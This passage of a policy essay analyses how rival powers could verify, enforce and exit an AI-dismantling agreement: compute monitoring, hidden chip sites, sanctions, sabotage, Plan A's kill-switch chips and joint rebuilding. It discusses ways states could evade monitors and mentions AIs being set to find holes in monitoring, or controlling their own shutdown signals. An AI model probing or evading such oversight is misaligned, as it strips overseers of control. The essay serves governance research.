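Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 if capacity doubles every year. If Δ is 12 months, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 3.9 months after two years, and the agreement holds until month 12.4. If Δ is 18 months, it holds until month 22.8. If a six-month lead is enough, the countries cannot sustain any agreement at Gan's monitoring cost.

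This part of the model is the closest to a reconstitution race, but it describes countries that could restart quickly because they kept everything. The claims that follow are inferences from it.

Dismantling slows the response. In Gan's main example, the leader can restart immediately, and a two-month delay brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. By the same formula, a three-month delay, the rough estimate for restoring saved weights on stored chips, would bring it to about month seven. A ten-month delay, the estimate for retraining on 500,000 stored chips, would rule out the agreement from the start.

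However, a cheat whose programme has been dismantled must rebuild too, which gives the other side some time back. If the response is to rebuild, the earlier formula for the length of a cheat's monopoly becomes:

time to detect < rival's rebuild time + time for its lead to become decisive − own rebuild time

Suppose a six-month lead is decisive. If both governments have saved weights and need three months to rebuild, each has six months to detect the other's rebuild. If only the cheat has saved weights and the honest government needs ten months, the honest government would have to detect the cheat's rebuild a month before it began.

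The window might also stop shrinking. In Gan's pause, it shrinks because compute keeps growing. If the powers destroyed their chips and built no more, any hidden stock could only shrink as its chips wore out, and the window might lengthen unless algorithms improved enough to compensate. But if the shared AI ran on a growing number of chips in both countries, each country would have more and more compute within reach, much as in Gan's pause.

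The countries in Gan's paper also know how far apart they are. After a dismantling, countries would not know this, because either might have kept its old AI model. Inspectors could not tell how much time they had to detect and answer a rebuild, so a cautious government would plan for the shortest window.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what declared chips are doing and making sure that nobody is using undeclared ones. It describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, another attaches devices that read the data passing between chips, and a third attaches devices that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states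 could eventually become confident that others were complying, but many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

**Chip production**

New chips would be the easiest for inspectors to track, because so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from the factory through packaging to its installation in a monitored building, and halting any factory where this cannot be done. The method does not depend on how many chips a violation would take, but it does not cover chips hidden before the tracking began.

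**Declared data centres**

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Uranium inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its material, but as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, prohibited computing leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from permitted computing. Inspectors therefore have to monitor the chips while they are in use.

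An ordinary power meter may be enough to catch secret training. A training run repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter could pick out this pattern when somebody hid a training run among a data centre's ordinary work. Most runs were caught within a day. Runs using the best disguise it found still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but they needed 93% more compute to get the same result.

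This would help against a tactic that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes, in which a cheat experiments on a small secret cluster and then uses a large monitored one for the main training run. It would not help much against a government that had kept its old weights. Running a finished model does not produce the training rhythm, so a national model running in one of the shared AI's data centres might produce meter readings like those of the shared AI. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips could run a model but not take part in a large training run. This method has the same gap, because the government could still run its old model.

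To catch a restored model, inspectors would need to confirm which model each chip was running. Baker and colleagues describe ways to do this, such as recording the data that passes between chips and rerunning samples of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Governments would have to develop and install this equipment before the scare. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research, though they think physical access to data centres could often substitute for missing technology.

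**Hidden sites**

Inspectors would have the least assurance about chips at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a facility with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. They cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. If a state is actively hiding its chips, they do not think inspectors could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

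Electricity records might reveal smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. They would stand out on a meter of their own. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar methods to find cannabis growers who were stealing roughly that much power per site, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

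A more careful cheat would put the chips at a large business, where the site's normal electricity use would hide theirs. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample. The table shows how many visits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site. The rows for 2,100 and 21,000 chips use Parshall's results for training runs of 10^26 and 10^27 operations over two years, and the other two rows apply the same method.

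| Hidden chips | Sites, with 16 chips each | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 223,000 |
| 2,100 | 131 | 5,300 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 1,100 |
| 21,000 | 1,313 | 530 |

The American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, or 7,500 in three months. If a state scattered 10,000 chips across 625 sites, with 16 at each, an inspectorate of that size would probably find one of the sites before the state could restore its old model. It would be very unlikely to find a lone site with 16 chips, which have enough memory for a model of about one terabyte. Putting more chips at each site would not help the state much, because fewer than a thousand American sites could conceal as many as 2,048 chips.

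These figures assume that inspectors never overlook a hidden chip, can trust the electricity data and can enter any building they choose. Parshall considers a government looking for cheats in its own country, and does not analyse how a government hiding its own programme could falsify records, delay visits or generate power off the grid. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the rival's power lines, and either country seems unlikely to agree to that easily.

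Unusual hiding places, such as the seabed, may be less of a worry. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100s on the seabed but would struggle to maintain them. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, faults interrupted the run every three hours on average, and many such faults need a technician to fix them in person. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables such a site would need, and other countries could track them. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre as a factory.

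People might expose a rebuild that the instruments missed. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips would need about one repair visit a year, so even a scattered programme would employ technicians and electricians who might talk. Governments could start whistleblower schemes and interviews with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues caution that the success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about the programme and how loyal they were. A dozen trusted officers with a few dozen chips might keep their work secret for years.

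### When openness helps an attacker

Information that lets a rival check compliance can also help it win a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because, in Gan's summary, the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a state's security. Iran has made the same complaint about inspections of its surviving nuclear sites.

Inspectors who count chips in a data centre learn where it is, how it gets its power and perhaps how it is guarded. If they also examine what the chips are doing, they may learn about military plans or find flaws to exploit in a cyberattack. A government with few chips left would have more reason to worry, because the inspectors' records might show an attacker everything they would need to destroy.

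Gan's model leaves this problem out because it includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Suppose the exposure harms each country by 0.5, a third of what it gains from restraint. By his formulas, the most monitoring the countries would accept falls from 0.056 to 0.037 findings per month, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months. The agreement would then last less than six months instead of almost 19.

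Earlier negotiations ran into similar difficulties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed Cold War agreements, and how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It suggests that AI inspectors visit only the largest clusters, where they might check randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also compares AI with biological weapons, and warns that arms control without credible verification may add little to security.

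Technology could reduce the exposure of secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose rough location could be verified from how quickly they respond to signals from servers around the world, without revealing their exact address. Baker and colleagues focus on methods that would confirm which model is running without disclosing its weights or data. These methods would mostly help inside declared data centres. Settling a suspicion about an undeclared site still requires an inspection, which the government may refuse because it is hiding something else, such as a missile factory.

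### Sanctions

The mildest answer to a rebuild would be economic. MIRI's draft treaty provides for sanctions, visa bans and export controls, followed by action to disrupt a prohibited project if they fail. Such penalties might discourage a government from starting. Parshall uses a standard rule for this, in which cheating is worthwhile only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter a government from rebuilding if the penalty is as large as the gain, but the chance has to be 80% if the gain is four times the penalty. A government that expected its new AI to make it immune to sanctions would expect almost no penalty, and almost no level of inspection would deter it.

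Sanctions are unlikely to stop a rebuild once it has begun. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Iran's breakout time still fell from a year to about a week. A great power restoring an old model would need only a few months and could work with what it already had. Cutting off its imports of chips and machinery would matter much more if it had to build a new factory.

### Matching the rebuild

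In Gan's model, the answer to cheating is to restart one's own programme. He asks when a government would really do this, because a cheat will ignore a threat that it does not believe. Restarting regains some strategic control but costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. The threat is credible if

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > extra cost + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Z is the value of strategic control, and χ is the share of it that the government would hold in a race. Y is everything else the government would lose in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is p₁ if one country advances and p₂ if both do. In the example, Z is 4, χ is one half, Y is 1, the extra cost is 0.6, p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 40%. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side 0.8, so the government would restart.

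A misalignment scare could reverse this result. If the scare raised p₂ above about 53% and changed nothing else, the government would do better to wait, and the threat to restart would not deter a cheat that understood this. Gan finds the same effect when he replaces his mild risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. In that case, no amount of monitoring deters a cheat until 6.1 months of safety research have made the threat to restart credible. The agreement then lasts until month 10.4.

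The fear that makes a government reluctant to start a race can also make it reluctant to respond if a rival starts one. This matters less if both governments are equally frightened. It would be dangerous if one had a hidden model it trusted and the other had only bad experiences with the shared AI.

### Sabotage and strikes

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival's AI project by force is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb the data centres as a last resort. States would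 expect this response, which would deter them from trying.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to use inspections to reassure one another, so that nobody bombs a harmless data centre by mistake.

After a misalignment scare, a government that feared all advanced AI might hesitate to build its own to match a rival's, but it would have a strong reason to disable the rival's. Barnett and Scher note that states might resort to sabotage out of fear of a misaligned AI as well as fear of a rival's advantage. They add that deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and do enough damage to stop it.

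Critics doubt that these conditions would last. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to hackers. If states learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr's warning about a hair-trigger balance applies to the other condition, because rivals might disagree about how much progress justified an attack.

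Both objections apply with more force to a dismantled programme. A small secret cluster has no customers and need not connect to the internet, so hackers would have few ways in. It could also be hard to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. That may be true of the enormous sites that companies build now, but by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, a site with 1,000 chips would not be easy to find.

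Suppose a state has divided 10,000 chips among ten sites. Its rival has a 70% chance of knowing about each site and a 90% chance of destroying any site it knows about. An attack would have about a 1% chance of destroying all ten sites. On average, it would destroy 63% of the chips, and the remaining 3,700 could run almost 150 copies of a two-terabyte model. The weights would almost certainly survive, since the state could have copied them anywhere. These odds are invented, but the American and Israeli experience in Iran suggests they are not too pessimistic. The attackers had studied a handful of large, well-known plants for years, and bombing them in 2025 seems to have delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon by about six months.

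A strike would be much more likely to stop a large retraining run. At Parshall's estimate of 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 500,000 H100s would use about 800 megawatts, and a state could not easily hide or move them. But the attacker would be bombing a country that probably still had nuclear weapons, based on evidence that might be wrong. By the reasoning about preventive war that applied to Iran, an attack so dangerous makes sense only if the attacking government is nearly certain of both the threat and its ability to remove it.

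The sites that are hardest to find may also be the least urgent to destroy. By the fivefold rule, a country with few chips would improve its AI slowly, which would give its rival more time to search, negotiate or rebuild. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the restored model is not already dangerous, for example by being able to break into the rival's power grid.

Seizing the shared AI's data centres would give a government far more chips at once. If soldiers surrounded the buildings, its rival would probably notice within hours and would know exactly which sites to attack. But if the government quietly loaded a saved model onto a fraction of those chips, the meters might show nothing unusual, and the rebuild could be well advanced before anyone objected. Unless both sides had agreed beforehand on a way to disable the data centres, the rival could stop the work only by attacking machines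 that still ran its own supply chains.

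## Arrangements that could make a race less likely

If two powers dismantle so much of their AI programmes that rebuilding would take years, each has a long time to notice and stop a rival that cheats, but both would go years without an AI of their own if the shared AI failed. If they could rebuild within weeks, they could soon replace a failed shared AI, but a cheat could finish rebuilding before anyone noticed.

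How much warning a long rebuild gives depends on how a government would respond to it. Suppose one power rebuilds 20% faster than the other and a six-month lead is decisive. Based on the rough rebuild times given earlier, the table shows how soon the slower power would have to notice a secret rebuild.

| What each side keeps | Slower side's rebuild time | Faster side's head start if both begin together | Time to notice if the answer is to rebuild | Time to notice if another answer takes a month |
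|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved weights and 10,000 chips | 3 months | 0.6 months | 5.4 months | 7.4 months |
| A working chip factory | 14 months | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 16.2 months |
| No weights, chips or factory | 54 months | 10.8 months | Too late from the start | 48.2 months |

A long rebuild time helps a government that can respond in some other way, such as by disabling the rival's chips, but it hurts one that can only rebuild, because the same 20% difference in rebuild time gives the faster power a longer lead. If both powers took equally long to rebuild, a government that could only rebuild would have six months to notice its rival rebuilding in every row of the table.

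### Deeper dismantling

The powers could close their chip factories as well as give up their models and chips. This would rule out a quick race between two honest governments, but it would also make cheating more rewarding. A government that had secretly kept its model weights and 10,000 chips would still need only about three months to rebuild. Its honest rival would need four and a half years, so the cheat could have the only national AI for more than four years.

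Some people who want to dismantle the chip industry expect that powers frightened enough of AI to destroy their own factories would be too frightened to start a secret AI project. That may be true when the powers sign, but four years later, fear of the shared AI could give them a reason to start one.

*Thinking About Global Zero* (O'Hanlon, 2010), a working paper by a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution think tank, proposes a less thorough kind of nuclear abolition. O'Hanlon wanted countries to destroy every weapon and keep no bomb material at the ready, because such stocks would leave nuclear weapons too close to the centre of military planning. But he thought the ban should generally allow any activity if inspectors could not verify a ban on it, and that countries should keep fairly robust plans for rebuilding.

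Under O'Hanlon's rule, an AI settlement would let each side keep a copy of its old model, because nobody can verify that a government has deleted its weights. It would concentrate on chips, which inspectors can count. An honest government would no longer have to fear a rival's hidden copy, because it would have a copy of its own. But each side's breakout time would shrink to the time needed to get enough chips running, and thieves would have two dangerous files to steal.

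### Equal rebuild times

Rebuild times might be easier to equalise for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI rebuild times depend mostly on chips, which inspectors can see. Two governments could bring their rebuild times closer together by adjusting how many chips each kept and whether the chips were installed in a data centre or stored in crates. But differences in skill and in the quality of old models would remain.

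Getting both governments to want equality may be harder. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal.

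### Plan A

Plan A proposes a US-China deal and includes unusually detailed preparations for its failure. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Unlike the settlement in the opening scenario, it keeps national AI companies in business. Under the plan, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders after the deal in 2029. In the mid-2030s they pause development when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

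Because the world keeps building chips throughout, a collapse could start a far faster race than the one the deal had stopped. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the powers to enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's new data centres. The arrangement has four parts:

1. Auditors from both countries follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres and monitor what they do there.
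2. New chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.
3. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces can reach them.
4. If the deal fails, both sides lose their new data centres and fall back on cold storage, an agreed stock of compute that each has kept in reserve.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Under Plan A, governments would deliberately make their own data centres easy to destroy.

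In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why the data centres would be near the rival. If Chinese troops approached an American data centre in Mongolia, its staff would presumably wreck the chips to keep them from the enemy. Both sides would lose their new chips without anyone firing missiles at buildings outside Washington, which could start a world war. Kokotajlo would use the electronic switch as well as the exposed sites, because someone might hack the switch. Another member of the team thinks that sites further from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two sides might fight over them, one might successfully defend its own, or both might decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble.

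One member of the team gives about a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake it or come close enough to force the other countries to act. Friedman cites the team's more exact figure of 48% for a breakdown. If the risk were the same every year, 50% over ten years would mean about 7% a year, or 24% over the four years of the opening scenario. Arms agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. *Introducing Plan A* contrasts START and its successor, which together lasted for decades, with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

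The plan is also unlikely to be adopted. Its creators' individual estimates of the chance range from 3% to 15%, according to Friedman, while 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but thought narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible.

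Two of the team have since proposed a smaller first step, limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable (Larsen and Dean, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which governments could use to set up Plan A or the halt that MIRI favours.

### How large a reserve?

Cold storage could also help two powers that had dismantled their programmes, though Plan A was not designed for that situation. If each side kept a large reserve, a few hidden chips would matter less, as Kahn argued about hidden warheads, but both sides could also rebuild quickly.

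The table compares reserves of different sizes, using the earlier figures of 25 chips for each copy of a two-terabyte model and 10^27 operations to train a new model.

| Reserve on each side | Cheat's advantage with 10,000 hidden chips | Copies of the old model the reserve could run | Time to train a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monopoly | None | No chips to train on |
| 10,000 chips | 2 to 1 | 400 | 7.9 years |
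| 100,000 chips | 1.1 to 1 | 4,000 | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 chips | 1.02 to 1 | 20,000 | 58 days |

A reserve of around 100,000 chips, with a sealed copy of the old model, looks like a reasonable compromise. Each government could run thousands of copies of the old model to examine the shared AI, but would need most of a year to train anything new. Keeping the chips in crates, away from any large power supply, would add some warning, because using them would first take weeks of visible work. The reserve would also have to survive an attack, which is a reason to divide it among several sites.

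Plan A's reserves would be far larger. Davidson, the Forethought researcher, says they would match what each country had before the deal. The project's estimates imply a world stock of around 300 million H100 equivalents at that point, and China's 8% share would give it about 24 million to fall back on. Reserves that large would be ample insurance, but using them would return both countries to the race of 2029 almost immediately.

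### Would anyone destroy the chips?

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson gives three reasons why mutually assured compute destruction might fail. First, with so much compute available, an intelligence explosion might last only days, so inspectors who took several days to notice it could be too late. Second, even if they caught it halfway, the cheating side could copy its new weights and methods out of its data centres just before losing the centres, and start the next race ahead. Third, it could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for holes in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards against doing this.

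Destruction might also be too slow. The cheating country could secretly disable the off switches in its chips, disrupt its rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Banning each country's forces from the region around its own foreign data centres would help. A third AI power would complicate matters further. If some of Europe's data centres were within America's reach and the rest within China's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those within China's reach.

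Davidson worries most that a government whose rival cheated would be unwilling to destroy the rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation, which prevents a first attack in nuclear deterrence, would here protect the cheat. The victim would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robot-run industry, or the cheat could soon replace what it had lost. In Plan A, such factories and industry make up most of the physical economy by then, and the cheat could destroy the victim's in return.

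China would have an extra reason to hold back. In Plan A's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Of the compute in cold storage, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. Davidson points out that falling back on cold storage would therefore reduce China's compute from roughly half of America's to a tenth. China would keep the algorithms it had learned during the deal, and probably much of the chip technology. It would also gain time, because by the fivefold rule an intelligence explosion would again take about a year instead of less than a day. Whether that was worth the loss of relative compute would depend on whether China's leaders feared a misaligned AI more than an American one.

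Kokotajlo accepts that destroying chips would be hugely expensive, and thinks it should be, because governments might otherwise threaten to do it over a tariff. He expects dangerous work to be detected quickly because research logs would be public in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could check them.

Kokotajlo also concedes that a rival might not act. In his example, a new American president restarts the race after real progress on alignment. Other governments doubt that the work is safe, but not enough to wreck their own economies by acting. He thinks even this would be better than no deal, because the world would have gained several years and other countries would still act if the danger seemed grave. But this defence relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says bad judgement by regulators is the team's greatest worry.

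Kokotajlo calls Davidson's preference for limiting chips rather than software "a very reasonable alternative", but he prefers Plan A, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute would also let developers use safer designs that might need ten times as much.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the AI Futures Project has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. At one point in the scenario, an American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a Chinese company's research until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a warning about AI would come from experts who often disagree.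 Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation.

Friedman adds that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. The owner of a vulnerable data centre, unlike the owner of a missile submarine at sea, might feel it had to use the chips before losing them, and a false alarm could lead to seizure or destruction.

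These problems would be serious in a misalignment scare. The auditors in the opening scenario disagree about what they have found, as 1a3orn expects experts to do. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb a violator's data centres without human approval as a possible remedy for unwillingness, but two powers that had just lost confidence in their shared AI could hardly rely on that.

The "continue" messages would be more useful, at least if the shared AI did not handle them itself. Either government could use them to switch the shared AI off, or to stop the other from running a national model on its chips. Distrust of the AI should also make both governments more willing to lose those chips, unless food or electricity supplies depended on them.

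### Rules for rebuilding

O'Hanlon thought that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons had to include a way to end it. He wanted the rules in place beforehand and proposed several:

- If one country broke the treaty, others could rebuild. More controversially, they could also do so if someone developed a particularly lethal pathogen.
- A country that suspected a violation could take its intelligence to the United Nations Security Council before the other side had finished a bomb.
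- The United States would keep access to dormant facilities, perhaps at Los Alamos, so that it could build a modest number of warheads within months. Other countries could do the same.
- The United States would declare that, even if the Security Council rejected its case, it might still rebuild under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

The clause on pathogens is the closest to what an AI settlement would need. A misalignment scare can happen without either government breaking the agreement, so rules that covered only violations would give them no lawful way to protect themselves.

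Taking evidence to the Security Council would settle little between the United States and China, because each has a veto, but it could help them understand each other. A government that wanted a national AI only for protection could present its evidence and announce what it was rebuilding, and one that rebuilt in secret would find it harder to claim self-defence later. O'Hanlon's Article 51 declaration weakens this arrangement, because a frightened government could go ahead whatever the Council decided. He included it mainly to reassure American allies, who might otherwise build their own nuclear weapons, and hoped nobody would use it.

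### Leaving an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how governments might end limits on AI, and compared treaties on subjects ranging from warships to the ozone layer. None of the treaties set criteria for deciding that it had served its purpose and could end. Most of their exit rules cover a single country that wants to leave. The required notice ranges from three months in New START to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

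For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Without such an outsider, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause, so two powers with no serious competitor would have no legal way to leave. But Finke also warns that countries are more likely to violate agreements that leave them too little freedom, and they would most want that freedom during a misalignment scare.

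Four months' notice may also be too long or too short, depending on whether a government can start rebuilding before the notice runs out. A government with saved weights and 10,000 stored chips could restore its old model in about three months, so if it started as soon as it gave notice, it would finish before it had formally left. The rival would get the full four months' warning only if the chips had to stay in storage until the notice ran out, but a government that thought the shared AI was dangerous would be reluctant to wait that long.

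A fixed expiry date has a similar weakness. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can prepare for it. After a dismantling, both governments would know from the date when to expect a race to rebuild.

### Rebuilding together

A joint rebuild could protect both governments without giving either a lead. Schelling thought rivals might manage to rearm together under inspectors' supervision. Two AI powers could agree in advance on the steps for rebuilding their programmes together.

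Suppose each government has 10,000 chips in cold storage and a sealed copy of its old model. After a scare, inspectors release 1,000 chips to each, enough to run 40 copies of a two-terabyte model, and both governments use them to examine the shared AI. Every two weeks, inspectors release another 1,000 to each if both have kept to the rules. If one government broke into its whole reserve, the other would find out by the next release at the latest and could do the same. The lead would be about two weeks, as long as both could install chips equally fast.

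Joint repair would also require less trust, because governments would not have to choose between restraint and protection. In the earlier payoff example, protection worth 0.5 raised the confidence needed to wait from 50% to 75%. If joint repair offered the same protection, 60% would be enough.

The two governments might still disagree about whether the evidence justified starting. Letting either start the process alone would prevent a deadlock. A government could abuse this to get its old AI back, but its rival would get its own back on the same day, so the government would gain little unless its old model was much better than its rival's.
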